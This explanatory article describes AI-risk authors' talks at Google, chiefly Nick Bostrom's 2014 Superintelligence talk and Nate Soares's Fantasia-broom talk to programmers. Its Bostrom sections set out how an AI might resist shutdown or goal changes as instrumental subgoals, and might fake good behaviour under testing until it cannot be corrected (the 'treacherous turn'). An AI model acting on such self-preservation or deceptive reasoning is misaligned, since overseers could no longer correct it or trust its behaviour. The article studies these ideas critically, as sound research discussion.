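# AI Risk Authors at Technology Company Speaker Series

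## How corporate speaker series work and why touring authors visit them

In a corporate speaker series, a company regularly invites outsiders to speak to its employees, usually for about an hour and often on camera. Many of the guests are authors on tour with a new book. The series with the fullest public record is Talks at Google, which began as Authors@Google and which Google employees run as volunteers. Its recordings go on YouTube, so a talk to a couple of hundred engineers can reach an audience many times that size.

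Several of these guests have come to warn about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at Google in 2014 about machines far more capable than people. Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell later took related arguments to technology companies, and in 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky toured with a book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is its thesis. A technology company is an odd place to make that case, since some of the listeners may be building what the speaker is warning about. An author might soften the argument for them, make it more technical, ask them for something that it would make no sense to ask of a bookshop crowd, or give the same talk as everywhere else. The approach depends partly on how the visit comes about and on who the author thinks is watching.

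### How a visit comes about

At Google, a visit usually starts with a publisher. The most detailed description comes from a former volunteer host, albertcory50, in *Culture at Google, Part Two*. Big publishing houses send authors on tour to sell books, and Google had become a standard stop. Cliff Redeker, who ran the speaker programme, sent volunteers catalogues of forthcoming books from Penguin, Random House and other houses, and the volunteers signed up to host the authors they wanted. There was usually no competition for a little-known author. Celebrities' agents rang Google when there was a book or film to promote, and by the time an ordinary volunteer heard of the visit, somebody else was already hosting it. Cold invitations could fall through, as when albertcory50 spent several calls arranging a visit by Matt Weiner, creator of the television series *Mad Men*, and Weiner's people cancelled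 shortly before the date.

Alexander (2008), an author with no large publisher behind him, wanted to speak at Google. A recent speaker had told him that a Google employee has to sponsor each speaker, so in *Do you work at Google?*, a post on a blog about happiness at work, he asked whether any of his readers worked there. An anonymous commenter who claimed to be a Google employee replied that they had nominated him and hoped colleagues would do the same.

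Either way, the decision seems to have rested largely with one enthusiastic employee. So when a writer who thinks AI may be catastrophic speaks at Google, the visit is good evidence that somebody at the company wanted to hear the argument, but very little evidence of what management thought of it.

The host reads the book and introduces the author, as Boris Debić introduced Bostrom in 2014. Some visits are interviews, and others are lectures followed by audience questions. Staff attend during the working day. Investigative journalist Antonia Juhasz's *Video of Authors@ Google* lists her talk at the Mountain View headquarters on Monday 1 December 2008, from 1 to 2 p.m., for company staff only.

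Employees in other offices watch by video. One of the volunteers who started the series described the early arrangements in an undated Google post. In 2005 the events took place only in Mountain View. The volunteers then tried videoconferencing equipment from outside suppliers, with mixed dignity: when the linguist Noam Chomsky spoke at the new Boston office in 2008, an employee had to bring the equipment from New York, and the hosts unplugged the refrigerators in the café to cut the background noise. In 2011 the volunteers streamed a talk live to the public for the first time. The speaker was the novelist George R. R. Martin, and more than 25 Google offices tuned in. (The post doubles as an advertisement for Hangouts, Google's own video-calling product, and gives it much of the credit for the growth of the series. That part deserves some discount. The dates and the refrigerators probably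 don't.)

Publishing a recorded talk is a separate step, and at least in the early years it needed the speaker's agreement. McCurley (2007), in *Videos of talks*, explained from inside Google's research team that Google taped most talks so that employees who had a scheduling conflict or worked at other sites could watch them. "When appropriate", speakers could then choose to release the recording on the web. A later, undated Google page describes all the talks as recorded and available on YouTube, which may reflect a change of practice or just loose wording. For the earlier years, an author may therefore have visited even if no video was published, and speakers helped decide which talks were released.

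### When Google's series began and how large it became

Google's own posts give different starting dates for the series. Leoni (2017), in *Talks at Google*, a post on the company's official blog, gives 2006, as does the undated series page. Choung (2011), in *1000 @Google Talks videos now on YouTube*, gives autumn 2005. Erika Choung, one of the volunteers, writes that a few employees noticed that interesting people were already visiting the building, set up a formal programme, and opened it with the writers Malcolm Gladwell and James Surowiecki. The founding volunteer who wrote about the refrigerators also gives 2005.

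Outside evidence favours autumn 2005 over 2006 as the start of the series. The journalist John Battelle was touring that autumn with *The Search*, his book about Google, and his post *Reading at Google* describes a talk he gave to employees at headquarters in October. By December he had given another at the company's New York office, which he describes in *Google New York* (2005). The trade publication Adweek, summarising a San Francisco Chronicle report by Tamara Straus, also said that Google had hosted authors since the fall of 2005. Opaterny wrote in *Authors@Google* (2007) that the series had been going for over a year by April 2007, which fits both dates. Leoni adds that the series began with talks by Google employees and only later included authors. If so, it began before the first author visits, which makes 2006 harder to defend.

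The series grew quickly from a few events a year. By April 2007, according to Opaterny, it had spread from Mountain View to seven offices in the United States, plus London and Dublin, and its guests that year already included the novelist Martin Amis and Hillary Clinton, then a senator. In March 2011, according to Choung, the volunteers uploaded their thousandth video to YouTube. Two months later, Bookforum's *Paper Trail* (2011) called Google's campus a necessary stop on a book tour and credited it with more than a thousand author talks since 2005. Bookforum was probably referring to the same thousand videos, but its description was imprecise. Choung's count included videos from many offices, and by then the guests included musicians, chefs and presidential candidates as well as authors.

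By June 2017 there had been more than 4,000 events, and Leoni said the pace was about 12 a week across all offices. That agrees with the founding volunteer's figure of more than 50 a month. It works out to more than 600 talks a year, compared with an average of roughly 360 a year since the start, so most of the growth must have come late.

The 2017 total is the latest dated one. Google's series page still lists about 12 talks a week but doesn't show when anyone last checked that number. Authors did keep visiting. The podcast directory Podchaser lists episodes in which Guy Kawasaki and Ali Abdaal visited to discuss books published around the beginning of 2024.

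Google has also acquired more formal rules for outside speakers. *Google Approved Speakers*, an undated page that the booking agency Engage wrote for Google staff, describes a list of pre-approved speakers who cost less than $25,000, a review for anybody not on the list, and a recommended lead time of at least 60 days. Teams that want to invite politicians, public officials or members of the press need a business reason related to their core work. Requests for speakers with a history of commentary on sensitive political topics are "unlikely to be approved". The page covers bookings in general and does not mention Talks at Google, so the volunteers may follow different rules. If the same rules apply, a journalist like Juhasz would find it harder to get in today than in 2008. Restrictions on politicians go back further. As albertcory50 recalls, nearly all the presidential candidates used to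 visit, until Google stopped inviting active candidates because the practice was legally a little questionable.

### John Battelle's visits in 2005

Much like the AI authors who followed him, Battelle visited Google in October to tell employees unwelcome things about their own company. *The Search* acknowledged Google's importance, but it also covered privacy concerns and allegations of arrogance and self-dealing, and he recalled wondering whether the audience would boo him off the campus. Nearly 200 people came. Some were in the book or had helped him with it, including the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI with Stuart Russell.

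At Google, Battelle read passages on the company's early years and its future, then took questions, which he found "challenging and very, very thoughtful". One employee asked what the company should do if it built the "Google Grid" and succeeded, and he said he had no idea. Another asked what he would do if he were running Google, and he said he would buy a video business and set it free. A third asked what might make the company fail, and he gave two answers from his book. Google could lose focus by encouraging thousands of people to pursue their dreams, and it could struggle to manage its growth, as it was then hiring more than ten people a day. Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, came up afterwards to talk. While signing copies, Battelle asked each person how long they had worked there, and the average was about six months. He called the visit the highlight of the tour so far.

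The New York talk in December drew another 200 or so people from an office of more than 400, split mostly between advertising sales and engineering. This group instead spent some time on privacy and on Battelle's proposal that companies like Google should let people see and edit the data held about them, give them a share in its ownership, and tell them how it is used. They also talked "a lot" about the media industry, whose changing business models affected many people in the city.

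The same author had noticeably different discussions about the same book at two offices of the same company within about two months. He attributes the difference to the New York audience's interest in media and does not mention changing his argument. This is one man's informal account and therefore weak evidence, but it points to a possible mistake in judging whether a speaker adapted a talk for a company. Audience questions shape an event even when the speaker has changed nothing, so the prepared part of a talk is better evidence of tailoring than the whole event.

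Critical guests also seem to have been common. Bookforum noted in 2011 that Evgeny Morozov had recently visited Google to argue that internet freedom had a dark side, before an audience it regarded as techno-utopian. Choung cited the atheist Christopher Hitchens and the pastor Tim Keller as examples of the range of views. Google employees had been inviting speakers who disagreed with them for most of a decade by the time Bostrom visited.

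### Why publishers send authors to offices

The practice is older than Google's series. Adweek reports that Yelena Gitlin, a publicity manager at the publisher Bloomsbury, started bringing authors to Microsoft and Starbucks in 2003 because people had become hard to get into bookshops and could often be found at work. That same year, Kim Ricketts left her job coordinating readings at a Seattle bookshop to start a company that arranged author events elsewhere. The company began with two clients and grew to serve companies and groups along the West Coast, according to Publishers Weekly's *Book Event Organizer Kim Ricketts Dies*.

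Ricketts estimated that 10 to 20 percent of people at a public bookshop event buy the book, compared with 50 to 80 percent at a corporate event, which also tends to draw more people. This difference best explains publishers' interest in corporate events. For an audience of about 200, the size of Battelle's, her estimate implies sales of 20 to 40 copies at a bookshop and 100 to 160 at an office. Some companies, including Google, also bought books for their employees, often a hundred or more at a time, which removes most of the publisher's uncertainty about the day's sales.

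These are the numbers of somebody who made her living from corporate events, and she does not seem to have published anything behind them. Her business did grow, however, which it would hardly have done if publishers had found the offices disappointing. A Seattle Times story of 2006, which survives online as KSL's *Authors on the celebrity circuit*, reports that her company went from 15 to 20 readings a month in 2004 to 30 a month in 2006, with 51 in that October alone. The same story follows the novelist Mitch Albom through a day of promotion in Seattle. He read to about 600 employees at Starbucks' headquarters, took questions from more than 250 fans in a Starbucks café, and finished at a literary salon with tickets at $50. He did not set foot in a bookshop. (Starbucks was selling his book in its cafés at the time, so its hospitality had a commercial side.)

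Booksellers had mixed feelings. Robert Sindelar of Third Place Books, near Seattle, told the newspaper that some shops depended on about five big author events a year and would close without them. He also thought publishers were misjudging their own interests, since an office event sells many copies of one title but none of the publisher's older books. Ricketts replied that most of her buyers did not go to bookshops regularly and would not have gone to the seven o'clock reading anyway. Carol Schneider of Random House saw room for both kinds of event, though she admitted that an author often had time for only one in each city. Karen West of Book Passage, a Bay Area shop, welcomed the trend, and her shop was finding corporate partners of its own. But she worried about publishers selling books directly.

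If a tour has room for only one stop per city, a company talk takes the place of an event for another audience, so the publisher has to believe that the company is the better venue for that particular book. For a novel, the reason to choose the company is sales. For a book about the dangers of AI, a second reason to visit a technology company is that some of the people in the audience can act on it.

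Google was one of several technology companies that hosted touring authors. Adweek also names Microsoft and Yahoo, and reports that some companies held author events weekly or even daily. Battelle was due to visit Microsoft and Amazon within two weeks of his first Google talk. Microsoft, Starbucks and Boeing used Ricketts's company to organise readings and sold the books there, while Google employees found and hosted the authors themselves.

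In emails printed in The Stranger's *The End of Words and Wine* (2010), Ricketts announced that she was ending her best-known public series to concentrate on companies. By then she had put on more than 2,100 events in seven years. Starbucks had revived its author series, and the retailer Nordstrom and the broadcaster CBS in New York had new ones. A partner firm in Washington was doing the same work on the East Coast.

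### The room and the recording

Sales in the room are only part of what an author gets from Google. McCurley noted as early as 2007 that releasing a talk on the web lets a speaker reach a much broader audience, and the difference in scale can be enormous. The talk by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had 1,769,392 views on YouTube by October 2022, according to albertcory50. If Kahneman's room was about as full as Battelle's, the online views outnumbered the people present by more than 8,000 to one. Most talks surely do far worse than that. Still, an author who agrees to publication knows that the employees may turn out to be a small minority of the people who ever hear the talk. (The company gains from the recordings too, and some critics regard such series as publicity.)

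Authors speaking at Google have good reason not to tell its engineers one thing and the public another when the talk is being recorded for YouTube. Tailoring is therefore less likely to show up in a published talk. If an author does include examples or requests meant for engineers, the author has chosen to do so publicly. If the author gives the standard talk, that may have more to do with the recording than with any view about the audience, and the author could have been franker over lunch.

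The AI authors' talks use two main terms. *Superintelligence* means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including science, engineering, persuasion and planning. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This can be difficult even with simple programs. Suppose a company sets a program to reduce the number of customer complaints, and the program makes the complaint form impossible to find. It has followed the literal instruction but not done what anyone wanted, and the staff will notice and correct it. The authors who visited technology companies were worried about a system with the same sort of mismatch that is capable enough to foresee the correction and prevent it.

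## Nick Bostrom at Google, 2014

Nick Bostrom spoke at Google's headquarters in Mountain View on the sixth of seven American stops on a tour for his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He was a professor of philosophy at Oxford and the founding director of its Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre for very large risks and the long-term future. The institute's tour schedule lists the Google visit for 1 p.m. on Thursday 11 September 2014. The schedule shows only what was planned, but the date fits the video's publication on 22 September. A blog post from the same week, *Nick Bostrom* (2014), reproduces Google's description of the video, which names Boris Debić as the host.

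Debić was no casual volunteer. A biography, weekend.hr's *Boris Debić*, describes him as a co-founder, producer and host of Talks at Google who spent 15 years at the company. He had trained as a physicist, and his jobs at Google included work on privacy, data centre locations, and the infrastructure for advertising and machine learning. (People usually supply such biographies themselves, so "co-founder" may be generous. Several employees seem to have a claim to it.)

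Questions began 45 minutes and 14 seconds into the recording, so Bostrom had no longer than that to present a book that The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called a "dense meditation" on AI. A viewer who collected recordings from the tour described each presentation as a very condensed summary of the book. The book is therefore a good guide to the argument that employees heard, but not to his wording or to what he left out.

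Google's description of the talk mainly argues from a comparison with gorillas. Humans dominate other animals because of certain capabilities of the human brain, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans might depend on the machines in the same way. Bostrom (2009) had already credited human dominance to brains instead of muscles or teeth in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book. The analogy shows why greater intelligence might bring power, but not that anyone will build such a machine or that it would use its power badly. Most of the book is about those questions.

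### Several routes to machine intelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers several ways of surpassing human intelligence. Researchers might program or train a general AI directly. They might also scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer, which he calls whole-brain emulation. Other options are to improve human brains biologically, connect them to computers, or organise groups of people and machines more cleverly, though he expects less from these.

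Bostrom thinks the direct route is the most likely. The economist Robin Hanson had written a book about a future in which emulations come first. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he and Hanson had different guesses about which technology would work first, but no philosophical disagreement on this question.

Several routes make the conclusion stronger, since an obstacle to brain scanning would not block ordinary AI research. Human brains also show that a physical system can have general intelligence. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce them, so their existence is weak evidence about whether engineers will match them this century.

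For dates, Bostrom relied on surveys of researchers. On a conference slide, Bostrom listed the years by which four groups gave a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, roughly meaning a machine that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person:

| Group surveyed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
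| Conference on artificial general intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Combined | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The exact years deserve little weight, because people who attend a conference on general AI presumably think it is feasible, and AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field. Selection bias is less of a concern with the most-cited researchers, who gave even odds by 2050, ten years later than the combined figure. Bostrom's argument requires only that general AI be likely enough, and soon enough, to justify starting work.

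### How fast capability might rise

Bostrom calls the period between roughly human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence the *takeoff*. His slides divide the possibilities into fast (minutes, hours or days), intermediate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). The book gives a simple formula for the speed:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human researchers supply the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts contributing most of it, and from then on every improvement adds to the effort available for the next one.

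Suppose that after the crossover the effort is proportional to the system's capability, *I*. What happens next depends on the difficulty:

- If the difficulty stays constant, *dI/dt = kI*, and capability grows exponentially.
- If the difficulty falls in inverse proportion to capability, *dI/dt = kI²*. Capability then goes to infinity in a finite time, which means that the model breaks down before then.
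- If the difficulty rises in proportion to capability, the two effects cancel, and capability rises in a straight line.
- If the difficulty rises with the square of capability, progress slows, and capability eventually grows only with the square root of time.

Self-improvement alone does not imply an explosion. Whether one occurs depends on recalcitrance, which nobody had measured for a machine of this kind. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive, partly because there might already be plenty of computing power when the right software arrived, so developers could immediately run many copies or run them faster.

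He also thinks people misjudge how far apart levels of intelligence are. In his later TED talk, in a passage that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reproduced, he says people picture the village idiot at one end of the scale and Einstein at the other. Bostrom argues that the two are close together from the standpoint of AI, and that a machine that reached the first might pass the second soon afterwards.

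A sceptic can answer that thinking is only one input to research. Chips take time to make, experiments can't be rushed, and researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. These limits would raise recalcitrance just as the system became more capable. Bostrom can reply that software changes need no new factory, and that the difficulty has to stay low only while the system goes from human level to well above it. This reply seems reasonable, but it is a better argument that a fast takeoff is possible than that one is likely. A takeoff over decades would leave much more time to notice and correct mistakes, so anyone who rejects a fast takeoff should also be less worried about the later steps in the argument.

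### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that a machine that understood everything would not necessarily aim to treat people well. He bases this on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" is the geometric word for axes at right angles, where you can't infer the position on one axis from the position on the other.

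The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If a system chooses whichever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips, better predictions will help it get more paperclips but give it no reason to pursue a different goal.

In the interview with Fitch, Bostrom makes the same point by objecting to the word "empathy", which he dislikes because it covers two different abilities, knowing what other people think and feel and caring about it. Psychopaths often understand people well without caring about them, and use that understanding to manipulate them. Bostrom expects a sufficiently advanced AI to be excellent at understanding what people think and feel, but he sees no reason to expect it to care about them unless somebody succeeds in designing it that way.

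The word "almost" covers a few exceptions, though they offer little reassurance. A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that only wants to become stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

A more serious challenge comes from moral philosophy. Perhaps there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would discover them, and anyone who really grasps that an act is wrong is moved not to do it. This would protect people only if all three claims were true, and many philosophers who accept moral truths reject the third. Bostrom can also reply that even if a superintelligence unmoved by morality doesn't count as fully *rational*, it would still predict and plan better than any human, which is what makes it dangerous.

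Engineers have a different objection, which is more natural for Google's audience. The thesis is about which minds are possible, but companies don't choose minds at random. Engineers build good bridges even though most possible arrangements of steel would make terrible ones. To get from possibility to danger, Bostrom also needs the claim that good goals are hard to specify and install, while crude substitutes are easy. He gives the example of an AI with the goal of making people smile, which might find that paralysing their facial muscles works better than telling jokes.

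Bostrom gave the same diagnosis in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers and thinkers. He described a machine "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want".

Whether developers can close this gap is an engineering question that the orthogonality thesis cannot settle. The thesis does rule out one popular reason for not worrying, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind without anyone having to make it kind.

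### Instrumental convergence

A machine that wants only paperclips sounds harmless enough, if a bit of a waste. The reason it might not be harmless is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent similar subgoals. Bostrom lists five of these:

- *Self-preservation.* If somebody switches the machine off, it makes no more paperclips.
- *Keeping the same goals.* If somebody changes it to want staples, its future self will make staples, which is bad by the standards it has now.
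- *Becoming more intelligent.* A better planner gets more paperclips.
- *Better technology.* Better machinery turns the same materials into more paperclips.
- *Acquiring resources.* Materials, energy and money are useful for making paperclips.

Most of the list would still apply if the goal were proving theorems or curing a disease instead of making paperclips. The machine resists being switched off because staying on, like ordering more wire, helps it make more paperclips. None of the reasoning involves hatred, fear or a survival instinct.

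The claim describes a tendency, with exceptions. An agent whose final goal is to be switched off has no reason to preserve itself, and a program that answers one question and then stops has little use for anything on the list. The claim applies best to agents that care about outcomes over a long period and can do a lot to affect them. A critic can therefore accept everything Bostrom says about paperclip maximisers and conclude that Google should avoid building such an agent.

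Limiting the goal helps less than one might expect. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so if it is designed to make success as probable as possible, it has a reason to keep acquiring resources for checking. Nate Soares later made a similar point at Google with a program for an enchanted broom. Telling the machine to stop when it is 95 percent sure removes the endless checking, but doesn't by itself rule out an extreme plan for reaching 95 percent. Still, the improvement suggests that the problem depends on details of design and not just on having a goal.

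People have all these subgoals too, since money and staying alive help with nearly any human project, yet most people don't try to take over the world. One reason is that others would stop them, but this works only while the parties have comparable power. Bostrom reminded Fitch that the Neanderthals fared badly after *Homo sapiens* arrived. Another reason is that most people care somewhat about others, which the orthogonality thesis implies we can't take for granted in a machine.

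### Why control has to come first

According to Google's description, humans have one advantage: "we get to make the first move". The builders choose the machine's initial design. Bostrom argues that they have to work out how to control it before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might be able to stop them from correcting it.

Bostrom divides methods of controlling an AI system into two kinds. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet or shutting it down automatically if it shows signs of dangerous behaviour. Motivation selection shapes its goals. He regards capability control as mostly temporary, because an isolated system is useful only if people act on its output, and it may be able to influence them through that output.

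Bostrom argued that developers could watch a system in a safe environment, see it behave well, and still release a dangerous one, because of what he calls the *treacherous turn*. A system with the wrong goals that understood its situation would have an instrumental reason to behave well while it was weak, since bad behaviour would get it altered or switched off. It would stop cooperating only when nobody could do anything about it.

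Suppose, for illustration, that developers think their system is equally likely to have good or bad goals. A system with good goals always passes the test, and one with bad goals passes 95 percent of the time by pretending. A pass then raises the probability of good goals from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If the bad system could fake a pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 91 percent. The value of testing therefore depends on how well a system can deceive its testers.

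Most engineers would object that technology becomes safe when people build something, it fails, and they fix it. Nobody could have written good aviation safety rules before there were aeroplanes, and it might be equally hopeless to work out how to control a machine whose design nobody knows. A system would also probably try to deceive its developers before it was good at deception, and they would catch it. That seems to be a weakness in the strict version of Bostrom's argument. Researchers would have much more to work with in a world with many clumsy early failures than in one where the first failure is final.

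Bostrom replied to Fitch partly that people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it, and this one might be too large to survive. He also compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Humanity has avoided nuclear war for 70 years, with some luck, but that record offers little reassurance about superintelligence. Nuclear technology is relatively simple to control, and the main danger is that somebody uses it on purpose, whereas the main danger with superintelligence is that it won't do what its makers intended.

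Foresight may not be enough either. As Bostrom told Fitch, the physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to a bomb and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish. Soon afterwards, afraid that Hitler would build one first, he helped bring about the letter from Einstein that led to the American bomb project.

The argument depends on five claims all being true: people will build such machines, the machines' capability will rise too quickly for people to correct problems, they won't have good goals by default, bad goals will lead to conflict with people, and developers won't solve control in time. Someone who gave each claim an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent would give all five together about a 33 percent chance. Independence is doubtful, and 80 percent may be far too high or too low for any of them. But the calculation shows how a person can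 doubt every step and still think the conclusion is worth a lot of research. Bostrom modestly told Fitch that there is enough initial reason for concern to make it worth looking in detail at what could go wrong.

### Ray Kurzweil's question

According to the viewer who collected the recordings, the first audience member to speak was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the world's best-known optimists about superintelligence. He wrote *The Singularity Is Near* and had himself spoken at Google in 2009. Slashdot's *Interviews* reports that Google hired him in December 2012 as a director of engineering, to work on projects involving machine learning and language processing. The Council on Foreign Relations later introduced him as the head of a Google team developing machine intelligence and natural language understanding.

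The viewer did not write down what Kurzweil asked, what Bostrom answered, or who spoke next. Kurzweil's and Bostrom's published views show where they differ, but not what they said in this exchange.

Bostrom and Kurzweil agree on a surprising amount. Both expect machines to surpass human intelligence, and both think the result could be wonderful. Bostrom complained to Fitch that trying to convey how good the future might be was like "living in a room with a low ceiling". Timing is not their main disagreement either. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from several years later, Kurzweil gives 2045 as the date by which people will have multiplied their intelligence many millions of times, which is well within the range of Bostrom's surveys.

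Kurzweil says "our" in his forecast because he expects people to merge with their technology, making the superintelligence of 2045 an enlarged humanity. Bostrom's central case is a separate system with its own goals. If Kurzweil is right, there is much less reason to ask whether the machine will care about people, because they will be part of it.

Bostrom's book contains a response in its discussion of brain–computer interfaces. The main obstacle to greater intelligence is what the brain can do with information, not how much it receives, since the eye already delivers nearly ten million bits a second. An implant that only brought in more data would not help much, and one that did most of the thinking outside the brain would be an AI that somebody still had to align. If ordinary AI reaches superintelligence before the merger happens, people may also have a separate agent to deal with.

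Kurzweil has a fair answer available. People and AI systems could improve together in many small steps, with people using each generation of tools to oversee the next. This would work well if progress were gradual and badly if one system suddenly pulled ahead, so much of the disagreement comes back to the speed of takeoff. (Bostrom also told Fitch that he tends not to use the word "exponential", because people now use it to mean "fast". Kurzweil has built much of his career on exponential curves.)

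### Berkeley, Oxford and the question of tailoring

Two other recordings from the same tour can be compared with the Google talk. In July, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI under control, announced that Bostrom would speak at the University of California, Berkeley, the day after his Google visit (*Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley*, 2014). In November, MIRI (2014) reported that BookTV, C-SPAN's book programming, had made a video and a transcript available. Bostrom also spoke at Oxford in October, at an event that the Oxford Martin School webcast live.

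| Talk | Scheduled date, 2014 | Organiser | Questions begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 11 September | Boris Debić (host) | 45:14 |
| Berkeley | 12 September | MIRI | about 53:37 |
| Oxford | 13 October | Oxford Martin School and partners | 51:38 |

The viewer who noted these times judged that the presentations were roughly the same and that only the questions were worth hearing for someone who had read the book. This is one person's informal judgement, but it is the most direct evidence on whether Bostrom adapted the talk, and it suggests he did not. If the presentations were roughly the same, he didn't make a different argument at Google, though he may have changed an example, softened his tone or added an appeal to engineers.

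The Google lecture was the shortest of the three, more than six minutes shorter than the Oxford lecture and more than eight minutes shorter than the Berkeley one. Bostrom may have cut something for Google, but the difference could also come from the introductions, which the timings include, or from the limits of a lunchtime slot in an office. The audio in Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2015) runs for 1 hour, 11 minutes and 53 seconds, which would leave about 20 minutes for questions at Oxford.

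The advertising was almost identical across venues. The Chicago Council on Science and Technology used the same passages about gorillas, the first move and a "controlled detonation" that appear in Google's description. The Future of Life Institute's *Nick Bostrom* (2014), which advertised his Harvard talk, opens with the same question about what happens when machines surpass humans. This shows that the organisers used the same publicity material and that nobody promised Google's staff a special talk, but it is weak evidence about what he said at Google.

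Berkeley is also an imperfect comparison, because MIRI organised the event and held it a short drive from Silicon Valley. It probably drew people who already knew the argument, some of whom may have worked for technology companies. Oxford is a better comparison. The best test on the tour would have been Seattle, where Bostrom was scheduled to speak at Microsoft's research lab at 1.30 p.m. on 9 September and at a sold-out public event in Town Hall that evening. Comparing the two talks could have shown whether he changed his material for engineers.

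Bostrom's institute may have had contact with Google before his talk there. A list of activities from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) includes a March 2014 event in Brussels called "Google@Thought" but doesn't name a speaker or topic. If Bostrom spoke there, he had already presented some of his material to a Google audience six months before the tour.

Bostrom's own account of the book mostly supports the view that he made the same case to everyone. He told Fitch that he had no real target audience in mind and wrote what an earlier version of himself would have found useful. His aims, which would make sense at both Google and Oxford, were to draw attention to the risk, break the control problem into parts that researchers could work on, and give people a more realistic picture of the future.

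In the same answer, however, he warned that if AI developers felt they were being treated as villains, they might band together and deny that there was any risk, which would make conversation impossible. He wanted the people building AI and the people working on its safety to become a single community. That worry would give a speaker good reason not to accuse a room full of Google engineers of endangering the world, and nearly as good a reason not to do so in Oxford, where any engineer could watch the webcast.

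## Nate Soares at Google: the argument put to programmers

When Nate Soares spoke at Google, he was a former Google software engineer running MIRI, the nonprofit that had organised Bostrom's Berkeley talk. He had no book to promote, so he doesn't really belong among the touring authors. His talk is useful because so much of it survives in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a modified transcript that shows step by step how he put the argument to programmers.

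Soares knew his audience from having worked at Google. In a later interview, Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*, he recalled coming across arguments about advanced AI while working there around 2012 and being surprised that they were solid. In mid-2013 he asked MIRI what it needed. He spent six months studying mathematics and AI, MIRI hired him as a researcher, and a little over a year later he became its executive director. He said there was little discussion in 2012 of where AI might lead, but did not describe Google as hostile to the subject. He thought Google's alignment research properly began in 2016.

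Soares gave the talk between May 2016 and mid-April 2017, probably towards the end of that period. It was inspired by a talk that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at MIRI, gave at Stanford in May 2016, which survives in abridged form as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. The Future of Life Institute reposted Soares's transcript on 18 April 2017, and in it he says that he spoke at Google "recently". The talk's absence from the half a dozen or so outside talks listed in MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) is only weak evidence for a 2017 date, because MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) also omits it from that year's speaking events and lists only the written version. Soares doesn't name a host or say whether he spoke as part of Talks at Google.

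The transcript is also described as "modified", and the copy on MIRI's site, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, differs in places from the one dated 18 April. In both, Soares imagines a box that can find the input that makes any mathematical function extremely large. In the April copy, he says he could use it to cause a random catastrophe but doesn't know how to do good with it. In MIRI's copy, he says he doesn't know how to use it to develop a new technology without causing a catastrophe. The transcript is therefore good evidence of his argument and examples, but less reliable for the exact words the engineers heard.

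### The broom as a program

Soares begins by rejecting the idea that an intelligent machine might throw off its programming. An AI system is its source code, he says, and the processor just keeps executing the next instruction. A program can rewrite its own code, including its goals, but only because the original code led it to do so. He has little patience with articles about AI that carry pictures of the Terminator. (A journalist once quoted him making fun of them, next to a picture of the Terminator.)

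He prefers Mickey Mouse. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the cauldron overflows. Soares asks how Mickey might have written the broom as software. He would start with an *objective function*, the score that the program is written to make as large as it can:

- 1 if the cauldron is full
- 0 if the cauldron is empty

Next, the program estimates the expected score of each available action. Since the score is always 1 or 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. An action with a 90 percent chance of filling it has an expected score of 0.9.

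Finally, the program searches for an action with a high expected score. Mathematicians write "argmax" for the input that produces the largest output. Soares calls his version "sorta-argmax" because a program doesn't have time to check every possible action and has to settle for a good one. He admits that accurate prediction and clever search are basically the whole problem of AI. Still, a programmer can see how the pieces fit together, and none of them requires the broom to have a will of its own.

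One difficulty is what Mickey's score leaves out. His real preferences would look more like this:

- 1 if the cauldron is full
- 0 if the cauldron is empty
- −10 if the workshop floods
- +0.2 if it's funny
- −1,000,000 if someone dies
- and a great deal more

The short score would be good enough if the broom could only leave the cauldron empty or fill it neatly. As Yudkowsky pointed out at Stanford, what the score leaves out starts to matter when the machine is capable enough to have other options.

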